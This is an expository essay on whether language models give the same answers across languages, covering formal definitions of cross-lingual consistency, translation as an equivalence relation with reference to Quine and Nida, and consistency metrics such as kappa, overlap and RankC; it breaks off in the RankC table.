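# Do language models give the same answer in every language? Translation as the test of sameness

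## What does it mean to require the same answer in every language?

A language model has cross-lingual consistency if it gives the same answer to a question whichever language the user asks it in. Current models often lack this consistency. For example, in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, "When was Kreeda Bharti established?" Kreeda Bharti is an Indian sports organisation founded in 1992, and its Wikipedia article exists only in Hindi. The model answers correctly in Hindi but often gives the wrong year in Hebrew.

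To find such failures, researchers translate a question, ask the model both versions and compare the answers. The two versions form a translation pair, which is a pair of questions in different languages, with one translated from the other or both written to mean the same thing. The method treats the pair as a single question, so its results depend heavily on whether both versions really ask the same thing.

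### How a model arrives at an answer

Given a prompt, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. The model therefore assigns each prompt a probability distribution over all possible responses. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) defines a prompted language model as this distribution. The Hindi question and the Hebrew question are different strings of text, and nothing in this process forces their two distributions to match.

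The probabilities come from training text, which covers the world unevenly. German websites often mention that Tobias Meister usually dubs Brad Pitt in German, but pages in other languages rarely do. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) tested models on facts like this one in *ECLeKTic*, using Wikipedia as a stand-in for training data. They chose articles that exist in only one of 12 languages, assuming that a missing article signals little interest, and so little text, in that language generally. A model can answer questions about these articles in the other 11 languages only if it transfers the facts from the first. More broadly, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) note in *PolyFact* that models trained mostly on English text hold a lot of knowledge that they fail to express reliably in other languages.

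### The requirement

In words: whenever two questions are translations of each other, the model's answers to them must mean the same. In symbols, write $M(x)$ for the model's answer to question $x$, $x \sim y$ for "$x$ and $y$ are translations of each other", and $a \equiv b$ for "answers $a$ and $b$ mean the same". Then

$$\forall x\,\forall y:\quad x \sim y \;\Rightarrow\; M(x) \equiv M(y).$$

This has two holes in it. Neither $\sim$ nor $\equiv$ has a definition yet.

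The first problem hardly matters for Kreeda Bharti, but Goldman and colleagues soon ran into it. They had to rewrite a Hebrew question about the television series "Survivor" to say "the Israeli adaption of Survivor", because a Korean reader would not assume the Israeli version as a Hebrew reader would. They discarded other questions, such as ones about the meaning of a particular word, because no translation was adequate. Their translation pairs therefore include only questions that could be translated, some of them after rewriting. It is also unclear whether $\sim$ behaves as a relation of sameness should, so that a chain of good translations always ends at the question it started from.

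It is easy to tell whether two answers are the same when they are years, but harder for nearly everything else. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) report asking a model in Italian where the Argentine lawyer Rubén Saúl Stiglitz took his degree. The model named the University of Buenos Aires when it reasoned in English and the National University of La Plata, which is correct, when it reasoned in Spanish. Those answers clearly differ. But another of their questions asks what goes into a Portuguese drink called Gloriao, and a model might answer "coffee" in one language and "coffee, or sometimes lemon peel" in another. Diskind and colleagues have a second language model decide whether such answers "convey the same core information", so the result depends on what counts as "core".

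### Why one answer can never break the rule

Requiring the same answer in every language is an unusual kind of rule, which computer security calls a hyperproperty. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes a system by its traces, where a trace is the record of one run. Some rules apply to each trace separately. For example, a single trace is enough to tell whether a run broke the rule "never write to the network after reading a file." A hyperproperty constrains the whole set of traces. A limit on the mean response time over all runs is one, because a slow run is acceptable if enough others are fast.

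Cross-lingual consistency is a requirement on sets of runs. Suppose the model answers "1986" to the Hebrew question. That answer is wrong, but it does not violate the requirement by itself, since a model that answered 1986 in every language would comply. Answering "1992" to the Hindi question does not violate it by itself either. The two answers together violate the requirement, and no further run can change that.

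That makes the requirement a 2-safety property. A safety property forbids a "bad thing" that shows up in finite time and that nothing afterwards can undo. In a *k*-safety hyperproperty, the bad thing involves at most *k* traces, and here *k* is two. Clarkson and Schneider credit the informal definition of 2-safety to Tachio Terauchi and Alexander Aiken, who meant any property "that can be refuted by observing two finite traces".

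The closest concept in security is observational determinism, which requires that if two runs start in states that a user with low clearance cannot tell apart, the runs must look alike to that user. Replacing "cannot tell apart" with "are translations of each other" and "look alike" with "mean the same" gives the requirement above. The analogy fails in one respect, because no one can stipulate what counts as a translation, whereas a security engineer can make the relation between starting states exact by stipulating which parts of the system a low-clearance user can see.

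Someone who reads conversations one at a time will never catch a violation of this rule, and neither will a user who speaks only Hebrew. Finding one requires running the model on both questions and comparing the answers. Clarkson and Schneider prove that this always works in principle, because any *k*-safety hyperproperty of a system reduces to an ordinary safety property of *k* copies running side by side. Black-box testing can reveal a violation, but even a thousand matching pairs can't prove that there are none, because there is no end to the questions one could ask.

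### When the model draws its answers at random

So far we have treated $M(x)$ as a single answer, but the software usually samples each token, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, it always takes the most probable token. Higher temperatures make less probable tokens more likely to be chosen.

The simple formula fails when a model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose a model answers "1992" with probability 0.7 and "1986" with probability 0.3 in both Hindi and Hebrew. It treats the two languages identically, yet one answer drawn from each will disagree with probability $2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.42$. Two answers drawn in Hindi disagree just as often. This is the model's repeat disagreement, the rate at which it contradicts itself when asked the same question twice in the same language. A test that ignores it would report all of it as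 a difference between languages. The risk is greatest for low-resource languages, those with little training text, where *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) reports significantly higher run-to-run variation.

Setting the temperature to zero can make a model's answers more consistent, but it can also change them. On the Kreeda Bharti question, Piratla and colleagues got 1986 every time at temperature zero. At the default temperature, the answers averaged 1991.7, with a spread of about eight years.

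A better repair is to compare distributions of answers. Clarkson and Schneider's counterpart is probabilistic noninterference. It requires any two starting states that look alike to the low-clearance user to produce every observable outcome with the same probability. Two runs are no longer enough to refute this rule. In their formal model, a trace can record the probabilities, so a finite set of traces may still refute it. Someone who sees only a chatbot's replies has to estimate the probabilities by asking many times, so any refutation is statistical.

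Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, compared the answers of four models across six languages. He drew ten answers to each question at each of two temperatures, converted them all into English, and measured the Jensen-Shannon distance between the languages' answer distributions. This distance is zero for identical distributions and grows as they overlap less. The average distance ranged from 0.13 between Spanish and Swedish to 0.28 between Bulgarian and Korean.

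Liu and colleagues turn the comparison into a definition. Start with a question in language 1 and let $\pi_1$ be the distribution of the model's direct answers. Then make a round trip: translate the question into language 2, draw an answer there and translate that answer back. The model is consistent on this question if

$$D\big(\pi_1 \,\|\, (\text{round trip})^{T}\big) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for some } T > 0,$$

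and likewise starting from language 2. Here $D$ is a measure of divergence between distributions, $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance, and the exponent $T$ means raising every probability to the power $T$ and rescaling so that they sum to one. Liu and colleagues include the exponent because a round trip chains three random steps and tends to blur the result.

That allowance is more generous than it looks. Suppose the model gives the correct year, "1992", with probability 0.9 in Hindi and 0.75 in Hebrew, and otherwise answers "1986". Raising the Hindi probabilities to the power one half and rescaling them gives exactly 0.75 and 0.25. With perfect translation, there is therefore no inconsistency under the definition, even though the Hebrew speaker gets the wrong year two and a half times as often. This may be the usual case. Piratla and colleagues estimate that for about 90–95% of the questions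 in their two test sets, answers in the second language are spread more widely around the same centre rather than centred elsewhere. Whether that counts as inconsistency depends on whether one cares about the model's answers on average or the answer a person gets from asking once.

### Consistency is not accuracy

Consider what could happen with Kreeda Bharti, taking one settled answer per language:

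| Answer in Hindi | Answer in Hebrew | Correct in | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 1992 | both | yes |
| 1986 | 1986 | neither | yes |
| 1992 | 1986 | Hindi only | no |
| 1975 | 1986 | neither | no |

People find the second row odd. A model meets the requirement if it gives the same wrong answer in every language, but not if it is right in only one. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023) deliberately chose this reading in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*. In one of their examples, BLOOM-3b, a small open model, completed a factual prompt with the same error in English, Spanish and Vietnamese. They count this as consistent because it suggests that the model draws on shared knowledge in all three languages.

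Accuracy scores alone don't show how consistent a model is across languages. A model that gets 50% right in each of two languages could be perfectly consistent, with the same right and wrong answers in both, or it could get opposite halves right and never give the same answer twice. Accuracy and consistency also don't reliably improve together. Across BLOOM models of increasing size, Qi and colleagues saw accuracy rise from 21% to 26% while consistency rose by about two points. Those models are tiny by present standards, but *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 30 models in six languages. Larger models are more accurate, yet several with over 20 billion parameters still vary noticeably by language.

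Accuracy and consistency are still linked, because where each question has one correct answer, a model that is always right is always consistent. A method that raises accuracy will therefore tend to raise consistency too. To separate the two effects, Diskind and colleagues sorted pairs of answers into three groups (both correct, one correct and neither correct). They then calculated how consistent a new method would be if the answers in each group matched only as often as they did under the old method. Ordinary prompting gave matching answers 49.8% of the time. Letting the model work through several languages and take a vote raised this to 74.1%, while the gain in accuracy alone predicted 68.1%. Accuracy therefore accounted for roughly three quarters of the improvement, and the other six percentage points were a separate gain in consistency.

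*Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) uses a one-way score that doesn't reward the second row of the table. The score is the share of claims a model judges correctly in English that it also judges correctly in another language. This seems the right choice for a fact-checking tool, but it measures something narrower than the requirement and takes English as the standard.

### Why people want it, and a first doubt

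The most common reason for requiring the same answer in every language is to serve all speakers equally. Goldman and colleagues want speakers of languages with little text on the web to have the same access to knowledge as everyone else, and they point out that English speakers would also benefit from facts recorded mainly in Hindi or Korean.

The language of a question can also affect which source a model relies on. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, up to GPT-5.5, two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in a language such as Korean or Bengali. They altered a fact in the English article so that the two articles contradicted each other, then varied only the language of the question. The models strongly tended to answer from the article in that language. Two people who ask the same question in different languages can therefore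 get contradictory answers from the same model, even when it has the same evidence. Ki and colleagues think the model should point out the conflict instead.

The case for requiring the same answer is even stronger for safety rules, though it has little to do with facts. Developers train models to decline some requests, such as for help in building a weapon. If a model doesn't follow such a rule in Zulu, anyone with a translation tool can get around it.

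The requirement is doubtful because some answers should differ between languages, or at least may. Manev's example is the nationality of a public figure with two passports. A model that names one country in English and the other in Bulgarian is correct in both languages, but it fails the requirement as written because its answers differ in meaning. In his measurements, the distributions were furthest apart for occupations (0.41), of which a person can easily have several, and much closer for capital cities (0.13). Some of what counts as failure under the formula is therefore a choice among correct answers. For other questions, such as whether to tip in a restaurant, the correct answer depends on the country the asker is in, and the language of the question is only a clue to that.

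## Is translation an equivalence relation?

The requirement of one answer in every language treats $\sim$, "is a translation of", as a kind of sameness. Mathematicians call such a relation an equivalence relation, and it has three properties:

- reflexivity: $x \sim x$ for every $x$;
- symmetry: if $x \sim y$, then $y \sim x$;
- transitivity: if $x \sim y$ and $y \sim z$, then $x \sim z$.

An equivalence relation sorts things into classes that don't overlap. "Has the same birthday as" is one, because it sorts people into 366 possible birthdays. "Lives within a mile of" isn't, because a chain of neighbours, each within a mile of the next, can link people who live at opposite ends of a country. If translation were an equivalence relation, each class would contain every version of a single question, and a model would need to give one answer per class.

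Tests rely on this more than one might expect. Liu and colleagues, for example, use question sets that translators made from English originals, and they average a model's consistency over every pair of languages. Their main experiment covers 12 languages, including English. In 55 of the 66 pairs, neither version is a translation of the other. Comparing the German version with the Korean one makes sense only if two good translations of the same English question are also good translations of each other. That is probably true for most general-knowledge questions, but it isn't guaranteed.

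Reflexivity is the least problematic property. A text is a perfect translation of itself, as long as the language is fixed. The string "Pain?" is a question about bread in French and about discomfort in English, and Liu and colleagues avoid such cases by assuming that no string belongs to two languages. Setting $y = x$ in the requirement gives $M(x) \equiv M(x)$. A model that sometimes answers the same prompt differently can violate this, but the violation comes from the model's inconsistency rather than from translation.

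### Two uncles

Chinese has separate words for a father's younger brother (*shushu*) and a mother's brother (*jiujiu*), and no everyday word that covers both. Chinese children usually take their father's surname, so the answer to "Would my uncle normally have the same surname as me?" is yes for a *shushu* and no for a *jiujiu*. For an English "uncle", the answer depends on which side of the family he comes from.

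Most translators would translate both the *shushu* question and the *jiujiu* question as the English "uncle" question. If $\sim$ is symmetric and transitive, all three questions are then in the same equivalence class. To meet the requirement, a model must give the same answer to both Chinese questions, but their correct answers are opposite, so a model that knows how Chinese surnames work and answers both correctly fails.

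Which property fails depends on what counts as an acceptable translation. If a translation may omit information but not add any, "uncle" is acceptable for *jiujiu* but not the reverse, so symmetry fails and transitivity holds. If a translator may add or omit a little, as working translators do all the time, the relation is symmetric, but small changes add up along a chain of translations, so transitivity fails. Forbidding any change gives an equivalence relation, but then the only Chinese translation of "uncle" is a phrase that lists every kind of uncle.

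Refusing to chain translations doesn't solve the problem by itself, because sameness of answers chains too. If a test contains both Chinese questions, each paired with the English one, a model that passes must satisfy

$$M(\textit{shushu}) \equiv M(\text{uncle}) \equiv M(\textit{jiujiu}),$$

and the two Chinese answers must match after all, at least if "means the same" is transitive for answers.

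The more likely error is harder to spot, because each translation looks correct beside the English. Someone writes the "uncle" question in English and sends it to translators. The Chinese translator picks *jiujiu* (mother's brother). The Swedish translator, whose language also forces a choice, picks *farbror* (father's brother) over *morbror*, the equivalent of *jiujiu*. The Chinese and Swedish questions are then about different men.

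### What grammar makes a translator add

Translators can often write around differences in vocabulary, such as kinship words, but differences in grammar are harder to avoid. To translate "you" into French, a translator has to choose between *tu*, for one person the speaker knows well, and *vous*, for a stranger, a superior or several people. English drops this distinction, so *tu* can become *vous* when a French text is translated into English and back.

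Losing the difference between "tu" and "vous" in translation usually does no harm. The capital of France is the same whichever pronoun the asker uses. But suppose a user asks a model to reword the message "Can you send me the report?" The French version shows whether the recipient is a friend or a boss, and a good rewording depends on that. Whether a translation is good enough therefore depends partly on the question, because a loss matters when the correct answer depends on the missing information.

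Gender can distort a test more, because a translation may have to add a gender marking that gives away the answer. English "my cousin" leaves the cousin's sex open, for example, but French requires *cousin* or *cousine*. Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev (2026), in *Recovered in Translation*, found a giveaway of this kind in a Ukrainian version of Winogrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank puzzles meant to require common sense. In the puzzle, people worry that wine will ruin the bed and the blanket, but one of the two survives, and the model has to say which. English grammar gives no clue, but the Ukrainian verb has a neuter ending, and "bed" is neuter while "blanket" is feminine. Anyone who knows Ukrainian grammar can therefore answer "bed" without using common sense. A model that gets this right in Ukrainian and wrong in English looks inconsistent, even though the Ukrainian question was easier.

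Their repair prints the verb with all four possible endings. That closes the leak, though it produces a sentence that no Ukrainian would write.

It is unclear how much such leaks distort scores. Yukhymenko and colleagues retranslated Winogrande into eight languages, and four small models scored an average of 3.4 percentage points higher than on existing translations. Gender endings can point to the wrong option as well as the right one, so removing these leaks could raise or lower scores, and the new translations also fixed other faults. In Ukrainian, three of the models improved, but the fourth, Google's Gemma 3 12B, dropped by 3.9 points.

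### The round trip, step by step

Liu and colleagues take into account that a text has many translations. Their comparison of direct answers with round-trip answers, written out in full, is as follows.

1. A translator $\tau_{12}$ is a random map from language 1 to language 2. Given a text $x_1$, it assigns a probability $\tau_{12}(x_2 \mid x_1)$ to each text $x_2$ in language 2. Given the "uncle" question, it might produce the *shushu* version with probability 0.6 and the *jiujiu* version with probability 0.4. A second translator, $\tau_{21}$, goes the other way.

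2. Let $\pi_2(y_2 \mid x_2)$ be the probability that the model answers question $x_2$ in language 2 with $y_2$, and define $\pi_1$ likewise for language 1. The probability that a round trip ends in answer $y_1$ is then a sum over everything that could have happened on the way:
$$R(y_1 \mid x_1) = \sum_{x_2,\,y_2} \tau_{21}(y_1 \mid y_2)\;\pi_2(y_2 \mid x_2)\;\tau_{12}(x_2 \mid x_1).$$

3. An $f$-divergence measures how far the direct answers are from the round trip:
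$$D_f(\pi \,\|\, \nu) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \nu}\!\left[ f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\nu(y)}\right)\right],$$
where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1) = 0$. The divergence is zero if the two distributions match. Choosing $f(t) = t \log t$ gives the well-known Kullback–Leibler divergence.

4. The model passes on $x_1$ if $D_f(\pi_1 \,\|\, R^{T_1}) \le \varepsilon$ for some $T_1 > 0$. Questions that start in language 2 have an exponent $T_2$ of their own.

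Liu and colleagues call $T$ a temperature, but a larger $T$ makes the distribution sharper, which is the opposite of what raising the sampling temperature does.

They rejected a stricter rule, under which an answer and its translation must have exactly the same probability, because of a measurement on Gemma 3 12B. The model continues "The capital of France is" with " Paris." with probability 0.90, but continues the German equivalent, "Die Hauptstadt Frankreichs ist", the same way with probability only 0.13. These figures are for one exact string, including the full stop, and a German sentence can carry on after "Paris" in many ways that each take a share of the probability. The lower figure therefore doesn't mean that the model is unsure of France's capital in German.

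The free exponent can close a gap like this. Suppose the remaining 0.87 in German is spread evenly over 29 other strings, at 0.03 each. Raising all the probabilities to the power 3.8 and rescaling lifts " Paris." from 0.13 to 0.90. But if some other string had a probability of 0.2, no positive exponent could lift " Paris." above it, because positive exponents never change the order of the answers. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the definition therefore requires the direct answers and the round trip to rank every possible answer identically. This requirement still applies to strings, so two strings with the same meaning count as different answers.

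In their experiments, Liu and colleagues compare how the model ranks a short list of candidate answers. They don't compute the divergence, because that would require summing over every text the model could produce.

### What the guarantees assume

Liu and colleagues derive a training method from this definition and prove that an ideally trained model would be exactly consistent, with $\varepsilon = 0$. The proof requires the translators to be invertible, so that translating a text into the other language and back always returns the original. Random maps can meet this requirement only if they are deterministic, with each text in language 1 having exactly one partner in language 2 and no two texts sharing a partner.

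For three or more languages they add another assumption, the cocycle identity. Translating from language $m$ to $n$ and then from $n$ to $\ell$ must give the same text as translating from $m$ to $\ell$ directly:

$$\tau_{n\ell}\big(\tau_{mn}(x)\big) = \tau_{m\ell}(x).$$

Invertibility and consistent composition correspond to symmetry and transitivity. Let $x \sim y$ mean that $y$ is the translator's output for $x$. If translation is invertible, the return translator takes $y$ back to $x$, so $y \sim x$. If translators also compose consistently, and $x \sim y$ and $y \sim z$, then translating $x$ directly also produces $z$, so $x \sim z$. If every text also counts as its own translation within its language, $\sim$ is an equivalence relation, and each class contains exactly one text per language.

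The uncle example violates the first of these assumptions. Both Chinese questions translate to the same English question, but invertibility allows each English question to be paired with only one Chinese question. With the probabilities above, translating into English and back recovers the *shushu* question 60% of the time and the *jiujiu* question 40% of the time. Invertibility requires 100% for both, which no English-to-Chinese translator can achieve because the two figures can't add up to more than 100%.

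The definition, unlike the proof, allows random translators, but it gives a strange result here. Suppose a model answers all three questions correctly. Asked in English, it replies "it depends", while the round trip through Chinese returns "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.4. The two distributions have no answer in common, so the model counts as maximally inconsistent, and no exponent can change this, since zero to any positive power is zero. By the same definition, a model that says "yes" to all three questions is perfectly consistent, though it is wrong about mothers' brothers.

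Even ordinary paraphrase violates invertibility. "Does my uncle share my surname?" and "Does my uncle have the same surname as me?" would normally get the same Chinese translation, but an invertible translator has to translate them differently. Invertibility alone is also easy to achieve. If we numbered all the texts in each language and paired them by number, the resulting map would be invertible and compose perfectly, but it would be nonsense as translation. The formal definition allows such a map because it takes the translators as given and doesn't require them to preserve meaning.

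In a finished test set, each question has one version per language, so pairing the versions within each row automatically satisfies both assumptions. The proof therefore guarantees agreement within each row, even if its versions differ in meaning.

In practice, the quality of a round trip depends heavily on the languages it passes through. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge sent 200 texts through eight sequences of languages and back, and had a language model score how much of the meaning survived. Leading open models scored above 88 through high-resource languages and below 50 through low-resource ones, on a scale where a score above 80 usually counts as faithful. A consistency score that relies on machine round trips would therefore make a model look far more inconsistent in low-resource languages, even if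 its answers there were just as good.

Getting the original text back from a round-trip translation doesn't prove that the outward translation was right, either. Skorobogat and colleagues report that researchers have used round trips to check translations since at least 1970, and that older statistical systems could pass by copying words untranslated. They consider modern systems free of this flaw.

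### Quine: is there a meaning to share?

An obvious fix is to define two questions as translations of each other if they have the same meaning. Translation would then be an equivalence relation, because having the same meaning is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. But "uncle" and *jiujiu* would no longer be translations of each other, and some questions would have no translation in some languages.

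The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine rejected this repair. He thought it rested on the myth of a museum where "the exhibits are meanings and the words are labels" (quoted in *Quine's indeterminacies*, 2013). On the museum view, a person who switches languages only changes the labels.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* retells Quine's best-known example. A linguist meets a speaker of a wholly unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai." The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit" and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" when rabbits are present and when they aren't. Every reply that supports "rabbit" supports "undetached part of a rabbit" equally well, because wherever there is a whole rabbit there are also its parts. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right, a stronger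 claim than that the linguist can never find out.

Quine came to regret the fame of this example. Raatikainen (2005), in *On How to Avoid the Indeterminacy of Translation*, quotes his complaint that "gavagai" illustrates a separate problem about what single words refer to. As a whole sentence, it translates firmly enough as "Look, a rabbit." Quine's larger thesis is that two complete translation manuals could each fit everything that speakers of a language are disposed to say, yet translate the same sentence into English sentences that are not equivalent. The closer a sentence is to what people can see in front of them, the less the manuals can differ over it. Dolan (1967), who presented the thesis to readers in machine translation, explained that evidence constrains the manuals, but only loosely.

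If Quine is right, someone could translate a sentence into another language using one manual, translate it back using another, and get a different sentence, even though neither manual contains a mistake. Within a single manual, a chain of translations may still lead back to the original sentence. Translation could then be an equivalence relation relative to a manual, though nothing would determine which manual is correct. Liu and colleagues' definition has this form, since a model is consistent or inconsistent only relative to a given pair of translators.

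Critics most often reply that Quine's argument depends on behaviourism, which few philosophers or psychologists still accept. Quine agreed that it depended on what he called behaviourism, but according to Raatikainen, he meant only that people learn a language from what others observably say and do. He accepted that people have inborn mechanisms for learning. Raatikainen argues that the familiar case against behaviourism doesn't apply to such a mild view. He also rejects the claims that the thesis depends on strict physicalism or on an outdated theory of verification.

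Yoes sets out another common objection, that a theory of language can posit meanings just as physicists posit things that go beyond their data. Predicting how people speak and translate would seem to justify positing meanings. But the theory would still need grounds for preferring one translation manual to its rivals, and Quine claims there are none.

Bostrom gives a more modest reply in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, arguing that indeterminacy is, in an interesting sense, a matter of degree, and that the degree is probably not very high. This seems right for factual tests. Rival manuals, by hypothesis, fit everything that speakers would say, including the year they would give if asked when an organisation began, so it is hard to see how choosing between them could turn 1992 into 1986. The thesis would matter more for abstract and contested vocabulary, far from anything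 one can point at. Quine himself never denied that translations can be plainly wrong. The uncle problem is worse for test builders than anything in Quine, and it arises even though everyone agrees on what all the words mean.

### Nida: the same message or the same effect?

Eugene Nida, an American linguist who worked on Bible translation, also held that "there can be no fully exact translations", but for practical reasons. No two languages match in the meanings of their words or in how they arrange them. A translator therefore looks for the closest available equivalent, and *Principles of Correspondence* (Nida, 1964) distinguishes two ways of being close.

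Formal equivalence stays close to the form and content of the original message. Dynamic equivalence aims to give new readers substantially the same relation to the message as the original readers had. For example, Paul's letter to the Romans tells Christians to greet one another with a "holy kiss". A formal translation keeps the kiss and explains the custom in a footnote. J. B. Phillips's English version, which Nida cites as an example of dynamic equivalence, has "a hearty handshake all around". A dynamic translation may also change "white as snow" to "white as egret feathers" for people who have never seen snow.

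A translator who took Phillips's handshake back into Greek would write about hands, and the kiss would be lost. Sticking to one type of equivalence doesn't solve this problem. Nida defines a dynamic translation as "the closest natural equivalent to the source-language message", but this relation may not hold in reverse, just as someone's nearest neighbour may live nearer to somebody else. The closest everyday English word to *jiujiu* is "uncle". If the closest Chinese word to "uncle" is *shushu*, translating back gives a different relative.

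Builders of consistency tests mostly need formal equivalence. If one version asks about kissing and another about shaking hands, we learn nothing about the model from different answers. But strict formal translation leads to oddities like the Ukrainian verb with four endings, and a model may have trouble with the odd wording. Most test builders therefore mix formal and dynamic equivalence. Goldman and colleagues, for example, reworded their "Survivor" question for Korean readers, which seems right but departs from strict formal equivalence. Nida held that the question "Is this a good translation?" will always have various valid answers, depending on the message, the translator's purpose and the audience.

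In *Criteria to be Used in Judging Translations* (1964), Nida lists equivalence of response among three basic tests of a translation. This test is circular if the respondent is the model under test, because any difference between its answers would show that the translation was bad, and the model could never be found inconsistent. People therefore have to judge the translation without seeing the model's answers.

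### Weaker relations

One alternative to a general relation is a list of checked pairs. Bilingual reviewers approve particular pairs of questions, and the requirement applies only to those pairs. For one question in 12 languages, checking every version against the English takes 11 comparisons, while checking every pair takes 66, and bilingual reviewers are scarce for some of those pairs. The results hold only for pairs on the list, so a claim about all 12 languages needs all 66.

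If a model must give the same answer to both questions in each translation pair, it must give the same answer along a whole chain of pairs, even when the first and last questions aren't translations of each other. The reviewers therefore also need the right standard for accepting a pair. A useful one is whether a correct answer to one version would also be correct for the other. For the surname question, "uncle" and *jiujiu* fail this test, since "it depends" is correct for one and "no" for the other. If every pair on the list passes, a model that answers everything correctly will meet the requirement, however long the chains are. The pairs must still be translations, though, because "What is the capital of France?" and "What is the largest city in France?" are different questions with the same correct answer. The reviewers must also know what a correct answer would be, which rules out many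 questions that people ask chatbots.

Test builders can also tie every version to a formal statement outside any of the languages. Wikidata, Wikipedia's free sister database, stores facts as triples of subject, property and value, such as (France, capital, Paris). Each item and property has a numerical identifier and labels in many languages. Removing the value leaves a question, (France, capital, ?), which test builders can write out in each language. "Expresses the same triple" is an equivalence relation for the same reason that "has the same birthday" is. Reviewers check each version against the triple, so 12 languages take 12 checks, and any two versions that pass are comparable.

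This deliberately builds Quine's museum of meanings and gives each meaning an identifier. It can also distinguish kinds of uncle, because Wikidata has separate properties for a person's father and mother. A *jiujiu* is a male sibling of the mother, and a *shushu* is a male sibling of the father, born after him. English "uncle" becomes a list of alternatives, so a question about someone's uncle is clearly different from one about their *jiujiu* or *shushu*.

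This method still depends on translation, however, because someone has to judge whether a Korean sentence expresses the property "capital", and volunteers who add labels in different languages may understand a property slightly differently. A triple also specifies only the fact and omits the rest of the question, including its tone, the choice of *tu* or *vous* and any hint about who is asking. The largest limitation is scope. Triples suit questions about capitals, birthplaces and founding dates, such as that of Kreeda Bharti, but they can't represent a request for help with building a weapon or the question of whether a war was justified.

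## How do we decide whether two answers in different languages agree?

The requirement also needs a definition of $\equiv$ ("means the same") for answers that may be in different words and scripts. Test builders can limit what the model may answer, which makes comparison trivial. Or they can let it answer freely and compare the answers using a translator or a second model, both of which make errors.

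### The same choice from fixed options

In a multiple-choice test, every language version has the same options in the same order, so two answers agree if the model picks the same letter. The raw agreement is the share of questions where the letters match. *MuBench* (2025), a collection of tests aligned across 61 languages, counts matching wrong answers as agreement, as Qi and colleagues do.

With more than two languages, there are several ways to turn the matches into one number. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) defines three. Suppose a model picks the same option in 11 of 12 languages:

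- Soft consistency is the share of language pairs that agree, here 55 of 66, or 0.83.
- Hard consistency is 1 if all the languages agree and 0 otherwise, so here it is 0.
- Mode frequency is the share of languages that give the most common answer, here 0.92.

Hard consistency can fall but not rise as a test adds languages, so a score over 12 languages isn't comparable with one over 60. Comparing each language only with English is also likely to overstate a model's consistency. *MuBench* reports that agreement with English is generally higher than the average over all pairs of languages.

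Fixed options miss whatever the model would have said without them. A model that can't produce the year Kreeda Bharti was founded may still recognise it in a list, and people who use chatbots rarely supply a list. Some matches are also luck. A model that guesses at random among four options in both languages will agree with itself a quarter of the time. The usual correction is a kappa score,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

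where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each answer comes up. The random guesser gets zero and a model that always matches gets one. Cohen's kappa compares two languages, and Fleiss' kappa handles more.

### The overlap of correct answers

An older measure needs only a mark of right or wrong for each answer, so it also works without fixed options. Qi and colleagues trace it to work by Zhengbao Jiang and others in 2020:

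$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{questions answered correctly in both languages}}{\text{questions answered correctly in at least one}}.$$

The score excludes questions that the model gets wrong in both languages, even if it gives the same wrong answer in each. For example, it isn't affected if the model answers in both languages that Kreeda Bharti dates from 1986.

Low accuracy in one language also caps the score. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly in English and 30 in Bengali. Even if it also gets those 30 right in English, the overlap is only one third, because 30 questions are correct in both languages and 90 are correct in at least one. The one-way score in *Fair Fact-Checking* has the same cap here, since at most 30 of the 90 questions answered correctly in English can also be correct in Bengali.

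### RankC

Qi and colleagues designed RankC to measure consistency separately from accuracy, by comparing how the model ranks a list of candidate answers in different languages. For the prompt "Steve Jobs worked for", the list has ten candidates, including Apple, Nintendo, Alexandria and Germany. RankC orders the candidates in each language by the probability the model gives them. Using ranks avoids comparing raw probabilities across languages. As Liu and colleagues found with " Paris.", these can differ enormously for the same correct answer.

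For a question with $N$ candidates, let $P@j$ be the share of the top $j$ candidates that the two languages have in common:

$$P@j = \frac{|\,\text{top } j \text{ in language 1} \,\cap\, \text{top } j \text{ in language 2}\,|}{j}.$$

The score for the question is a weighted average of these shares, and RankC is the mean over all questions $Q$:

$$\text{RankC} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i=1}^{|Q|}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i} w_j\, P@j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{-j}}{e^{-1} + e^{-2} + \dots + e^{-N_i}}.$$

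Each weight is about 2.7 times the next, so the top of the ranking dominates. With three candidates, the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Suppose the question is the capital of Italy and the model's English ranking is Rome, Paris, Milan:

| Ranking in the other language | $P@1$ | $P@2$ | $P@3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome, Paris, Milan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Rome, Milan, Paris | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.88 |
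| Paris, Rome, Milan | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Milan, Paris, Rome | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.21 |

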